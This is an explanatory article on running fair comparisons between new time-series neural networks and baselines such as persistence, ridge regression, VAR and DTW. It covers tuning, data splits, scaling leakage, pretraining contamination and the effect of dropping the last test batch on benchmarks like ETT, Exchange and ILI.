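# Fair comparison of a new neural network with baselines on small time-series benchmarks

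## What a controlled comparison measures

A time series is a sequence of measurements ordered in time, such as the hourly oil temperature of a power transformer or the weekly number of influenza patients. Most machine-learning research on time series concerns either forecasting or classification. A forecasting model predicts future values from a stretch of past values called the lookback window. The number of future steps it predicts is the forecast horizon. A classification model assigns a whole series to a class, such as a type of heartbeat.

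Researchers who propose a new neural network for either task usually support it with a table of errors. In forecasting, the table has kept much the same form since the paper that introduced the *Informer* network (2020). According to *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026), later papers adopted Informer's protocol of a few fixed datasets, horizons such as 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, and two error measures averaged over the test period. One column gives the errors of the proposed model, and the others give those of baselines, which are existing or simple methods. Neighbouring columns often differ only in the third decimal, and Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto ask what has really improved when a model lowers its error by 0.003. The answer depends on what else differed between the two columns.

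### Training, validation and testing

A neural network is a chain of layers, each a fairly simple calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2018), in *Deep learning for time series classification*, set out the usual routine. The weights start at random values. The network computes its output for some training examples, a loss function turns the error into a single number J, and an algorithm called gradient descent shifts every weight w a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

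w ← w − α · ∂J/∂w

Here α is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The program repeats this step for each small batch of examples. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch.

Training finds a network's weights, but the researcher has to choose its hyperparameters beforehand. These include the learning rate, the batch size, the number and width of the layers, the number of epochs and, in forecasting, the length of the lookback window. Normally the researcher tries several combinations and keeps the one with the lowest error on a validation set, which is data held out from training. The tuning budget is the number of combinations tried, or the computing time they take. The researcher can also use validation error for early stopping, which ends training once that error has not improved for a set number of epochs, called the patience.

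The model is evaluated on the test set last, and its error there goes into the table. Leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches training or the choice of settings. The test error then no longer shows how the model would do on new data.

In forecasting, researchers usually cut one long recording, in order of time, into training, validation and test sets. *MixBench-TS* (2026) defines this split exactly. Each example has an anchor t, the last observed step. With a lookback window of length L and a horizon H, the input covers steps t−L+1 to t and the target covers t+1 to t+H. An example belongs to the set whose period contains its whole target, although its input may extend into the period before. Examples in the test set are called test windows. The anchor moves forward one step at a time, so neighbouring test windows share nearly all their values.

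The two usual forecasting metrics are the mean squared error and the mean absolute error, and lower is better for both:

MSE = (1/H) · Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

MAE = (1/H) · Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

where yᵢ is the true value and ŷᵢ the prediction at future step i. The table then gives the average over all test windows and all series in the dataset. For classification the usual measure is accuracy, the share of test series that the model puts in the right class.

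A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Training the same network with another seed produces different weights and a slightly different error. An ablation is a version of the proposed model with one component removed or replaced. Researchers train and test it to measure what that component contributes.

### The models

Seven methods recur in the evidence on fair comparison:

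- LSTM (long short-term memory) processes a series step by step and carries along an internal memory that learned gates update.
- A temporal convolutional network (TCN) slides learned filters along the series; the filters cover only past values, at wider and wider spacing in the deeper layers.
- DLinear splits the lookback window into a trend and a remainder and applies one linear layer to each.
- PatchTST cuts each series into short segments and passes them to a Transformer, a network built on attention (an operation that combines parts of the input with weights computed from the input itself). It handles every series separately with the same weights.
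- iTransformer turns each whole series into one unit and applies attention between series.
- TimeMixer processes the input at several time resolutions with small fully connected networks.
- Nearest neighbour with dynamic time warping (DTW) trains no network. It gives a test series the class of the closest training series, measuring closeness after it has stretched or compressed the time axis, within a limit, so that similar shapes line up.

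### How small the benchmarks are

The most common forecasting benchmark is ETT (Electricity Transformer Temperature). *Informer* introduced it, with data collected over two years in two counties in China. Each reading consists of the oil temperature and six measures of electrical load. ETTh1 and ETTh2 have hourly readings, ETTm1 and ETTm2 have one every 15 minutes, and the split is 12 months for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing. The loading script in Hugging Face's *Electricity Transformer Temperature (ETT) dataset* counts a month as 30 days, so training ends at hour 12 × 30 × 24 = 8,640, and validation and testing take 2,880 hours each. The full file has 17,420 hours, according to *Wavelet-Energy-Driven Dynamic Patching for Time Series Forecasting* (2026), so the last 3,020 go unused.

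The Exchange dataset contains daily exchange rates for eight countries from 1990 to 2016. The ILI dataset contains weekly figures on influenza-like illness from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention for 2002 to 2021. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (2022), which introduced DLinear, gives both descriptions. Both datasets are conventionally split into 70% training, 10% validation and 20% test data.

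| Dataset | Series | Interval | Steps in file | Training steps | Test steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | 7 | 1 hour | 17,420 | 8,640 | 2,880 |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | 7 | 15 minutes | 69,680 | 34,560 | 11,520 |
| Exchange | 8 | 1 day | 7,588 | 5,311 | 1,517 |
| ILI | 7 | 1 week | 966 | 676 | 193 |

Papers do not all count training examples in the same way. *MSAR* (2026), which proposes a component that forecasts at a coarse time scale and then at a fine one, lists 8,545 for ETTh1, which is the number of positions a 96-hour window can take in 8,640 hours (8,640 − 96 + 1). Counting windows also makes the data look more plentiful than they are. With a 720-hour horizon, the ETTh1 test period yields 2,161 windows, but at most four of them have targets that do not overlap.

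The networks are large by comparison. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) counts 10.54 million weights in Autoformer, an early forecasting Transformer, when it predicts 96 steps of ETTh1, against 0.84 million in iTransformer and about 0.01 million in the linear model NLinear. The training period of ETTh1 has 8,640 time steps of 7 variables, or 60,480 numbers, so Autoformer has about 174 weights for each number. A network that large can fit the training data in many ways, and the fit it reaches depends a good deal on when training stops and on the other settings. The signal, however, is often simple. In *Seeking SOTA*, Saqur, Bergmeir and colleagues (2026) argue that most standard forecasting datasets have strong daily or seasonal cycles, which linear or classical statistical models capture well. This would explain why so many columns end up close together.

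Classification papers mostly use the UCR archive, which grew from 16 datasets in 2002 to 85 in 2015 and 128 in 2018 (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018, *The UCR Time Series Archive*). Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used the 85-dataset version, whose training sets range from 16 series (DiatomSizeReduction) to 8,926 (ElectricDevices). Twenty of these training sets have 50 series or fewer. Some test sets are also small. Beef has 30 test series, so classifying one differently changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points.

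### Two questions

A table of errors can show either whether an architecture, or some component of it, helps when all else is equal, or which method does best when each is used well. Papers often leave unclear which comparison is intended. A researcher trying to understand networks needs the first, and an engineer choosing a forecasting method needs the second.

To test one component, researchers have to keep everything else the same: the data, the inputs, the rest of the network and the training procedure. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Moretti, Marisca and colleagues, 2025) says that researchers can credit a gain to a sequence operator, the part of a network that processes the time axis, only if all other design choices are identical. Otherwise, the gain may come from one of those other choices.

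In a comparison of whole methods, each method should have settings that suit it. A learning rate that suits a Transformer may work badly for a linear model, and a method that benefits from a long lookback window should be free to use one. The researcher keeps the available data, the test windows, the metric, the tuning budget and the rule for choosing settings the same for every method. Good settings can differ widely between networks. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, for example, trained one network for 5,000 epochs at a learning rate of 1.0 and another for 100 epochs at 0.00001, with different optimisers.

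In a controlled comparison, "all else equal" can mean giving each variant the same hyperparameter values or equally good ones. Google's tuning guide *A scientific approach to improving model performance* divides hyperparameters into scientific ones, whose effect the experiment measures; nuisance ones, which must be retuned for each variant to make the comparison fair; and fixed ones, which stay constant and limit the conclusion to the values chosen. A researcher who trains a network with and without a component at a learning rate of 0.001 learns whether the component helps at that rate. That may be enough, but it can also mislead. The course notes *Benchmarking Optimizers* describe experiments that tuned only the learning rate, in which the training algorithm Adam looked worse than the older Momentum method. Later work traced many of those results to insufficient tuning.

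*MSAR* includes both kinds of comparison. The first runs every network with and without the new component at the same settings. On ETTh1, these are a lookback window of 336, two layers, a learning rate of 0.001 and at most ten epochs. Adding the component lowers iTransformer's MSE, averaged over four horizons, from 0.475 to 0.449. The second comparison uses each method's best configuration from a shared grid of 180 combinations of lookback window, width, depth and learning rate, with a limit of 50 epochs. In this comparison, iTransformer's MSE without the component is 0.425.

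So changing the settings improved iTransformer by 0.050, nearly twice the 0.026 gained by adding the component, and the tuned network without the component beats the untuned one with it. This does not refute the first result, but it means that the 0.026 gain is of little help in choosing a method. In the searched comparison, MSAR still comes first on ETTh1, at 0.401, but the best baseline, a network called DUET, is only 0.005 behind.

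Even with the same settings, whether a comparison is fair depends on what counts as part of the method being tested. MSAR trains in two stages and takes about 1.67 times as long as the single-stage baselines. In its ablations, leaving out the second stage raised the MSE on ETTm1 from 0.355 to 0.375. The comparison is fair if the extra stage counts as part of the method, but not if the aim is to test only the coarse-to-fine structure, since the baselines had no second stage.

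Moretti and colleagues consider it brittle to rely on contests between whole systems without first isolating the parts, though they see some merit in the argument that such contests drove fast progress in image recognition and protein folding. The strongest case for their position may be an older one from classification. Several papers reported that wavelets, which describe a series at many resolutions at once, improved accuracy, and credited the many resolutions. Dau and colleagues checked this on a dataset called CBF. Nearest-neighbour classification had an error rate of 0.148 on the raw series, 0.05 with a wavelet representation, and also 0.05 when they simply averaged neighbouring points, which involves only one resolution. The wavelet method did beat the baseline, but anyone who built a more elaborate multi-resolution method because of that result would have been wrong about what caused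 the improvement.

Some comparisons answer neither question. In its section on fair comparison, *Prototype-Guided Classification Sub-Task Decoupling Framework* (2026) takes some baseline accuracies from earlier publications and others from new runs at recommended or default settings. It does not tune any baseline to a dataset. The settings are not equal across models, and nothing shows that each baseline performs as well as it can.

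### What the gap is made of

Take the observed gap to be the baseline's error minus the proposed model's error, so that a positive number favours the proposed model. Then:

observed gap = architecture effect + tuning difference + input difference + evaluation difference + chance

The tuning difference covers how well each model was set up and trained. The input difference covers longer lookback windows and covariates, which are inputs other than the series itself, such as the hour of the day. An evaluation difference arises when researchers compute the two models' errors with different test windows, scaling or metric code. Any unreported or unequal condition that favours one model is a hidden advantage. The most familiar is hidden tuning, where researchers search the proposed model's settings more thoroughly than the baselines' and do not report it.

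The total difference in error can be divided exactly by changing one condition at a time, from the baseline's run to the proposed model's, and measuring the error after each change. Experiments by Moretti and colleagues provide an example. On Electricity, a dataset of 321 customers' hourly consumption, iTransformer without calendar covariates has an MSE of 0.167 at horizon 96, while their plain reference Transformer with covariates has 0.136. A direct comparison would favor the Transformer by 0.031. But giving iTransformer the same covariates lowers its MSE to 0.154. The reference Transformer also has a few parameters specific to each customer, and adding such parameters to iTransformer lowers its MSE further to 0.139. Covariates therefore account for 0.013 of the difference, customer-specific parameters for 0.015, and everything else about the two architectures for 0.003.

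The opposite mismatch hides a difference. Without covariates the reference Transformer scores 0.155, level with iTransformer's 0.154 with them.

These terms vary because the conditions interact. Adding covariates lowered error on Electricity by 0.013 for iTransformer and by 0.019 for the reference Transformer, so the share of the gain attributed to "input" depends on which change is made first. The terms also vary by dataset. Series-specific parameters lowered iTransformer's error on Electricity but raised it from 0.409 to 0.435 on Traffic, a set of road sensors. The effect of an architecture can therefore be stated only for particular conditions, and a gain that appears under several sets of conditions counts for more than a larger gain under one.

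The last term is chance, and its size varies widely. *Learning What to Share* (2026) reports iTransformer's error on ETTh1 over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.0007 at horizon 96 and 0.0089 at horizon 720. For the model proposed in *Wavelet-Energy-Driven Dynamic Patching for Time Series Forecasting*, the standard deviation of the average over four horizons is 0.0034 on ETTh1 and 0.0211 on ILI. Compared with these deviations, the 0.026 gain from adding MSAR's component to iTransformer looks reliable, but the 0.001 gain from adding it to DLinear on the same dataset does not. However, a linear model probably varies less from seed to seed, and the MSAR paper does not measure seed variation systematically.

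The share of variance explained by architecture depends on how far apart the models in a study are. One or two very poor architectures are enough to push it close to 100%, even if the best two cannot be told apart. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) found across 918 experiments that the choice of architecture explained more than 99% of the variance in its results, and the seed almost none. This does not establish that the best models differ from each other by more than the variation between seeds.

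## Choosing baselines and rerunning them

The gap between a new network and a baseline can be wide because the network is better or because the baseline is weak. Guarding against weak baselines takes fairly little time on small datasets, since the first four of the six baselines below usually run in seconds or minutes on an ordinary computer.

| Baseline | Forecast | What a win over it rules out |
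|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Repeats the last observed value | The model only follows the series a step behind |
| Seasonal naive | Repeats the last full cycle, such as the past 24 hours | The model has learned the daily or weekly cycle and nothing else |
| Regularised linear regression | Weighted sum of the lookback window, with a penalty on large weights | The nonlinear layers contribute nothing |
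| Classical statistical model | Small model with few parameters, such as ARIMA or exponential smoothing | A decades-old method would have done |
| Plain LSTM or TCN | Standard network without the new component | Any network trained with the same care would do as well |
| Strongest recent model | Best published competitor | Others have already got this far |

The persistence forecast is ŷ(t+h) = y(t), and the seasonal naive forecast is ŷ(t+h) = y(t + h − m·⌈h/m⌉), where t is the last observed step, h is the number of steps ahead, m is the cycle length, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

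Whether persistence or seasonal naive matters more as a baseline depends on the data. On Electricity at horizon 96, *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* reports an MSE of 1.588 for persistence and 0.193 for FEDformer, a 2022 Transformer. A model can beat persistence there by learning little more than that people use less power at night, so seasonal naive is the more informative baseline. On exchange rates, persistence is the harder one to beat.

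### Persistence and exchange rates

A random walk is a series in which each value equals the previous one plus an unpredictable step with mean zero:

y(t+1) = y(t) + ε(t+1)

In a random walk, the value h steps ahead is y(t) plus the sum of h independent, zero-mean steps. The lookback window contains no information about those steps, so the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is persistence, which repeats y(t). Its expected squared error is h·σ², where σ² is the variance of one step. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) therefore calls persistence the theoretically best forecast for such a series. More complex methods mostly end up following the series in the same way.

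Exchange rates come close to a random walk. Ross (2024), in *Time series benchmarks are broken*, plots the yen–dollar rate next to a simulated random walk, and the two are hard to tell apart. Economists can sometimes beat persistence by adding macroeconomic data or price levels, as Ross notes, but the Exchange benchmark includes neither.

In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, persistence has MSEs of 0.081, 0.167, 0.305 and 0.823 on Exchange at the four horizons. FEDformer, the best Transformer in that comparison, has 0.148, 0.271, 0.460 and 1.195. DLinear equals persistence at 96 and 336 steps but does clearly better at 720, with 0.643. This improvement may not reflect skill, because the 1,517-day test period has room for only two 720-day targets that do not overlap, and one or two trends that happened to continue could produce it. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2024) got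 0.801 for DLinear at the same horizon in *TFB*, a benchmark that reruns many forecasting methods in one common program.

Ross names Autoformer, iTransformer and UniTS as papers that leave out the persistence baseline. Without it, a results table can show which network has the lowest error on Exchange, but not whether any of them predicts exchange rates better than repeating the last observed value.

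More data of the same kind does not necessarily help a Transformer beat a simple baseline. *Forecast collapse of transformer-based models under squared loss in financial time series* (2026) uses euro–dollar rates at 30-second intervals from about 1,160 trading days and forecasts the next 30 values from the previous 451. The Transformers did worse than a simple linear benchmark, and in preliminary experiments larger networks did even worse.

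### Linear regression and vector autoregression

Ridge regression is the usual regularised version of linear regression. It chooses the weight matrix W that minimises

Σ ‖y − Wx‖² + λ‖W‖²

where x is a lookback window, y its target and λ the strength of the penalty. The solution is W = YXᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹, with the training windows as the columns of X and their targets as the columns of Y. There is no learning rate, no number of epochs and no seed.

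DLinear belongs to the same family. Its trend is a moving average of the window, which is itself a matrix product Mx, so the whole forecast is

ŷ = W₁Mx + W₂(x − Mx) = [W₁M + W₂(I − M)]x

and the bracket is just another weight matrix. Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*, showed that several popular linear forecasters are equivalent to ordinary linear regression in this sense. The direct solution forecast better than the trained versions in 72% of their test settings. A table with DLinear and two of its relatives therefore has something close to one baseline in three columns, and probably not in its best form.

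Vector autoregression (VAR) is a classical model for several series at once. It predicts the next value of every series from the last p values of all of them, and then feeds its forecasts back in to go further ahead:

y(t) = c + A₁y(t−1) + … + Aₚy(t−p) + ε(t)

Qiu and colleagues observe that the papers introducing PatchTST, FEDformer and Crossformer (a Transformer with attention across series) did not compare these models with VAR or linear regression. They ran the comparison themselves on five daily stock series (NASDAQ), seven 15-minute wind-power series (Wind) and ILI. The errors are MAEs on normalised data at the shortest horizon, which is 24 steps for NASDAQ and ILI and 96 for Wind.

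| Method | NASDAQ | Wind | ILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | 0.462 | 0.620 | 1.012 |
| Linear regression | 0.616 | 0.583 | 4.856 |
| PatchTST | 0.567 | 0.652 | 0.835 |
| NLinear | 0.522 | 0.640 | 0.919 |
| FEDformer | 0.547 | 0.697 | 1.020 |
| Crossformer | 0.745 | 0.590 | 1.096 |

VAR wins clearly on NASDAQ, where the networks have only about 870 days of training data. On Wind, linear regression beats Crossformer by a small margin, but it also has the lowest MAE of all 14 methods at the three longer horizons.

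Linear regression fails badly on ILI, with an MSE of 47.9 at 24 weeks, compared with 6.6 for persistence in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*. Forecasts normally get worse with distance, but here the MSE falls to 17.2 at 60 weeks, which suggests an unstable fit more than a difficult series. Qiu and colleagues do not explain the failure. A likely cause is that the model had too many weights for the data. A regression on 104 past weeks of all seven series has 728 inputs, and the training period yields only 549 windows of that length. Linear regression also does badly on PEMS08, a set of 170 traffic sensors, with an MSE of 78.5 at horizon 96. A penalty on large weights is designed for models with too many weights for their data.

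VAR can also go wrong because it feeds its forecasts back in as inputs, so any fitted growth compounds at every step. On ZafNoo, an environmental dataset with 11 series, its MAE reached 1.4 × 10²²⁹.

Qiu and colleagues found the same mix of wins and severe failures when they fit a separate model to each of 8,068 single series. Linear regression was the best of 21 methods on 929 series, more than any other method, and TimesNet, a convolutional network, was best on 685. But TimesNet had the lowest average scaled error, while linear regression's average was in the billions because it failed badly on some series. Qiu and colleagues attribute the networks' modest number of wins to the small amount of training data in each series.

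So "linear regression" in a results column may refer to almost any version of the method, and fitting it carefully is worthwhile. In *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, a carefully tuned linear regression beat iTransformer and Chronos Base, a large forecaster pretrained on many other series, on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark for pretrained forecasters. The benchmark's usual simple baselines are seasonal naive and DLinear, which the paper calls a low bar.

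Huang, Xu and Darlow (2026), in *How Good Can Linear Models Be for Time-Series Forecasting?*, used ridge regression throughout and searched over its lookback length, normalisation, penalty and data augmentation on eight standard datasets. Normalising each window by its most recent part almost always worked better than using the whole window. Series in the same dataset often needed different settings, and the best arrangement ranged from one shared model to a separate model for each series. The tuned models beat the Transformer, convolutional and fully connected baselines on six of the eight datasets.

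The table sets their MSEs, apparently for horizon 96, beside those that Qiu and colleagues measured at that horizon.

| Dataset | Linear regression (Qiu and colleagues) | Tuned ridge (Huang and colleagues) | PatchTST (Qiu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.420 | 0.369 | 0.376 |
| ETTh2 | 0.336 | 0.268 | 0.277 |
| ETTm1 | 0.359 | 0.297 | 0.290 |
| ETTm2 | 0.188 | 0.160 | 0.165 |
| Exchange | 0.226 | 0.081 | 0.083 |
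| Weather | 0.201 | 0.141 | 0.149 |
| Electricity | 0.731 | 0.130 | 0.133 |
| Traffic | 0.799 | 0.379 | 0.379 |

These columns come from different programs, so the small differences between ridge and PatchTST mean little. The drop from 0.731 to 0.130 on Electricity is too large to dismiss for that reason. On Exchange, the whole search ended at an error of 0.081, the same as persistence.

Such results could be evidence against the networks or against the datasets. The *Litmus Test* paper leans towards blaming the datasets and asks for benchmarks with more nonlinear data. Measurements by Qiu and colleagues give this some support. On PEMS04, which has 307 traffic sensors, Crossformer has an MSE of 0.112 at horizon 96, compared with 0.196 for DLinear. A network that only ties with ridge regression on ETT may still be useful on data like PEMS04, but its developers would have to show that.

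Plain networks need the same care. In the runs by Qiu and colleagues, the TCN's error is close to PatchTST's on PEMS04 (0.168 against 0.161) but about twice as large on ETTh1 (0.780 against 0.376). On Exchange its error is 0.727, about nine times that of persistence. The architecture evidently can forecast, so the poor results are probably partly due to its settings or preprocessing. Beating such results is not evidence for a proposed model. A baseline that does much worse than persistence needs to be explained, and often fixed, before it goes into the table.

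### Improving the DTW baseline

For classification, the UCR archive comes with three reference error rates, all from nearest-neighbour classification. They use Euclidean distance, DTW with no limit on how far it may stretch the time axis, and DTW with a limit chosen on the training set. To choose the limit, the curators classify each training series using the others and take the limit with the lowest error, or the smallest such limit if several tie. They describe this method as "quick and dirty", and it picks a poor limit on some datasets, mainly those with very small training sets.

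Dau and colleagues, who maintain the archive, think a new method must beat DTW, but that this is not enough because DTW is so easy to improve. A researcher can choose the warping limit more carefully by resampling, smooth the series first, use several nearest neighbours instead of one, or make the distance less sensitive to the end points. They argue that in many cases such changes close most or all of the gap to more complex methods. They think an hour spent on any one of them could improve the baseline on at least several datasets.

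The main example is the wavelet result on CBF, where simple averaging brought the same improvement as the wavelets. Adding wavelets to already smoothed data did not lower the error, which was 0.055 with smoothing alone and 0.057 with both.

More broadly, they believe that a good share of several hundred papers credit the wrong cause, but they illustrate this with only a few datasets and do not count the papers. They do point to one group, Li and colleagues, who went back to their own earlier wavelet classifier and found no statistically significant advantage over smoothing.

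A fair comparison would give the dynamic time warping (DTW) baseline any simple preprocessing that the proposed network receives explicitly or performs in its first layers. Leave-one-out error on the training set approximately predicts the best amount of smoothing and number of neighbours, so the researcher can use it to choose both.

### Copied and rerun results

Researchers often copy baseline errors from earlier papers, and they have decent reasons to. One is that rerunning baselines can take too much compute. Qiu and colleagues produced 1,400 results by running 14 methods on 25 datasets at four horizons, and they tried up to eight hyperparameter sets for each method. That could come to 11,200 training runs, more than a small group can manage. Another reason is that researchers know how to set up their own methods. NLinear's published MSE on ILI at 24 weeks is 1.683, but Qiu and colleagues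 got 1.998, and their rerun was also worse at the other three horizons. Anyone who used only the rerun would be comparing a new model with a weaker NLinear than the published one.

The opposite also happens, on a larger scale. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* lists Informer with an MSE of 0.847 on Exchange at horizon 96, in a column apparently taken from earlier work. Qiu and colleagues reran Informer and got 0.122. A new model with an MSE of 0.2 would beat the first figure by 76% but lose to the second. The rerun used different code and allowed other hyperparameters and lookback windows, and one cannot tell from the two published numbers how much each difference contributed.

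Even methods with no random element can give different results. A researcher told Dau and colleagues that their published DTW accuracies differed from a new run by as much as 6% on some datasets. The difference came from rounding, because one copy of the data had six decimal places and the other eight. Often this changed the predicted class of only one test series.

Rerunning a baseline does not help if the rerun puts it at a disadvantage. In the early papers on forecasting Transformers, the non-Transformer baselines predicted one step at a time and fed each prediction back in, so their errors accumulated over hundreds of steps. The Transformers mostly predicted the whole horizon at once. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* hypothesized that much of the reported gain came from this difference. Its one-layer linear models, which also predict the whole horizon at once,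 beat FEDformer by 20% to 50% in most cases.

A reasonable procedure starts by running the baseline's own code under its published conditions. If the error is not close to the published figure, something is wrong with the installation, the data or the original claim, and it is better to find out before changing anything else. The researcher then moves the baseline into the common set-up and tunes it there. Qiu and colleagues used a similar check, tuning each method until it approached or surpassed its published performance. If a rerun would take too much compute, a copied number is usable as long as the dataset version, split, scaling, inputs and test windows all match and the table marks it as copied.

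### Pretrained forecasting models

Since about 2024, the strongest recent model may be a time series foundation model, such as Chronos, TimesFM or Moirai. Developers train these models on a large collection of series from many fields, and users can then apply them to a new series without further training, which is called zero-shot forecasting. Running one as a baseline takes little compute, and beating it shows that training a new network improved on using a pretrained one. *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test* suggests that an older foundation model, such as Chronos Base, is no substitute for a well-tuned linear model. In *Are Time Series Foundation Models Ready for Zero-Shot Forecasting?*, from an ICML 2025 workshop, principal component analysis (a standard compression method) with a linear layer fitted to each dataset was competitive with the pretrained models.

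A foundation model's pretraining data may include the test series. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (2026) distinguishes direct leakage, where the pretraining data included the benchmark series itself, from indirect leakage, where it included a closely related series, such as one from another sensor that recorded the same weather on the same days. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Time Series Foundation Models*, write that a model can also learn the course of a worldwide shock such as COVID-19 from one series and forecast another better as a result.

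Meyer and colleagues traced the datasets behind the best-known pretrained models and found that only 7% had never been used for training or fine-tuning. The used datasets include small benchmarks. Lag-Llama, for instance, was pretrained on ETT series, so its errors on ETT are not comparable with those of a model that was not trained on them. Such overlap is harder to spot when one dataset has several names, as with the electricity data known as Electricity, ECL and ElectricityLoadDiagrams20112014.

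How much leakage helps is less certain. Meyer and colleagues cite an experiment with two versions of Moirai, one of which was pretrained on data that overlapped with 0.1% of the evaluation data. That version's average percentage error was 7.6 to 59 points lower than the clean version's. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) attributes a range of 8 to 29 points to the same group, perhaps from a later version of the paper. The two models had different training collections altogether, so the overlap may not be the only cause of the gap. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* criticises the earlier evidence for this reason. Its experiment isolates the effect by planting particular windows in the training data a known number of times and measuring how many exposures it takes before the model forecasts them better.

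A pretrained baseline may have trained on the test series, which would give it an advantage over a small network trained from scratch. If the small network still wins, this possible contamination makes the result stronger. A loss is harder to interpret, because the pretrained model may be better or may only have memorized the data. When the proposed model is itself pretrained, contamination may explain its gain over the baselines.

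The cleanest way to avoid testing a pretrained model on its own training data is to use data recorded after its cutoff date. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) recommends this over setting aside supposedly unused sources, because many developers do not publish their training data and a later version of the model may be trained on those sources anyway. *Foundation or Formula?* instead compares TimesFM-3 with automatically fitted ARIMA and exponential smoothing on new series generated from known formulas. No model can have trained on those series, but researchers still need real data to show that a method is useful.

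Only some of the standard benchmarks can be extended with newer data. For exchange rates and influenza, a researcher can add the newer figures as a second test period. ETT is a finished two-year recording, so the researcher has to search each pretrained model's list of training data for ETT under all its names.

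## Data splits and test windows

Two models' errors are comparable only if both models are tested on the same examples and neither model's training used any information from them. In forecasting, this depends on how the researcher splits and rescales the time series. We illustrate the steps with ETTh2, using a lookback window of 512 hours and a horizon of 336 hours.

### From one recording to test windows

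The researcher first makes the usual split by time.

| Part | Hours | First hour of the target | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1–8,640 | 513 to 8,305 | 7,793 |
| Validation | 8,641–11,520 | 8,641 to 11,185 | 2,545 |
| Test | 11,521–14,400 | 11,521 to 14,065 | 2,545 |

A split by time matches how people use forecasts, since the model learns from the past and predicts what comes later.

Cutting all the windows first and then splitting them at random gives nearly every test window a near-copy in the training set, because two windows one hour apart share 847 of their 848 values. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) tested how much this overlap raises the scores of networks that recognise a location in a mine from 14 seconds of smartphone magnetometer readings. Neighbouring windows of length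 L, cut s steps apart, share a fraction (L − s)/L of their values, which is 99.86% for L = 700 and s = 1. Under a random split, cutting the windows 100 steps apart instead of 2 lowered precision by a median of 0.256. Some of that drop comes from having fewer training windows at the wider spacing.

Even without overlap, a random split lets a model train on data from after the test date. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, estimated this effect on tabular datasets with a time column. Random splitting raised AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect classifier) by 0.023 on average where the data changed over time, and by almost nothing elsewhere.

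Researchers usually scale each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both of which should be computed from the training period alone. Computing them over the whole recording leaks some information about the level of the test period, but only through two numbers per series. Roth tested nine leaks of this kind on tabular data, and none raised AUC by as much as 0.005. It is unclear whether this result holds for time series, because the level of the test period can differ considerably from that of the training period.

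For forecasting, the change of units is probably the bigger problem. Papers report the MSE on scaled data, and

MSE (scaled) = MSE (original units) / σ²

If σ is 10% larger for the whole recording than for the training hours, scaling by the larger value lowers the reported MSE by 17% even when the forecasts are identical. That would look like a large improvement over results from correctly scaled runs.

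The researcher should then cut the windows within the periods already fixed. If the researcher instead cuts the windows first and then splits the ordered list, the last window before the split and the first one after it are one hour apart, and the first 335 windows after the split have targets that overlap with targets before it.

Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, compared cutting a series into windows before and after splitting it, using a small LSTM on 1,462 days of temperatures. With a single chronological split, cutting first usually lowered the root mean squared error by less than 5%. With ten-fold cross-validation, where each tenth of the data serves as the test set in turn, it lowered the error from 2.89 to 2.30 (20.5%) at the longest lag they tried. Ten folds create more boundaries than one split, but each fold has about 146 days, and only windows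 within a dozen or so days of its edges overlap with the training data. It seems doubtful that so few windows account for the whole 20.5%, and other differences between the two set-ups may have contributed.

Lookback windows at the start of a period include data from the previous period, as the *MixBench-TS* definition allows. The first test target begins at hour 11,521, and its lookback window covers hours 11,009 to 11,520. A forecaster at hour 11,520 would know those values, so using them is not leakage. Leakage occurs when a training target extends into a later period.

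Letting the lookback reach across the boundary also keeps the test set the same for every model. If the whole window had to fit inside the test period, there would be 2,880 − L − H + 1 test windows for a lookback of L hours and a horizon of H hours. With H = 336, that is 2,449 windows for a lookback of 96 hours and 2,033 for 512, so models with different lookbacks would be tested on different windows. When only the target has to fit, both have 2,880 − 336 + 1 = 2,545 windows. These windows should be used only to compute the final error, because choosing the stopping epoch by test error is leakage even when the split is clean.

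### The incomplete last batch

Programs evaluate test windows in batches, and 2,545 windows rarely divide evenly into batches. Many published forecasting programs used a setting called "drop last", which discards the incomplete last batch. With a batch size of 512, four full batches hold 2,048 windows, and the program drops the other 497, almost a fifth of the test set. Qiu and colleagues ran three models on ETTh2 with this setting on and got the following errors.

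| Batch size | Windows dropped | PatchTST | DLinear | FEDformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4203 | 0.4874 | 0.4120 |
| 32 | 17 | 0.4138 | 0.4831 | 0.4084 |
| 64 | 49 | 0.3999 | 0.4726 | 0.4022 |
| 128 | 113 | 0.3750 | 0.4539 | 0.3921 |
| 256 | 241 | 0.3561 | 0.4360 | 0.3825 |
| 512 | 497 | 0.3483 | 0.4251 | 0.3736 |

Raising the test batch size from 32 to 64 reverses the ranking of PatchTST and FEDformer, even though batch size at test time should only affect how fast the program runs. FEDformer is ahead by 0.008 on the full test set, and PatchTST is ahead by 0.025 at a batch size of 512.

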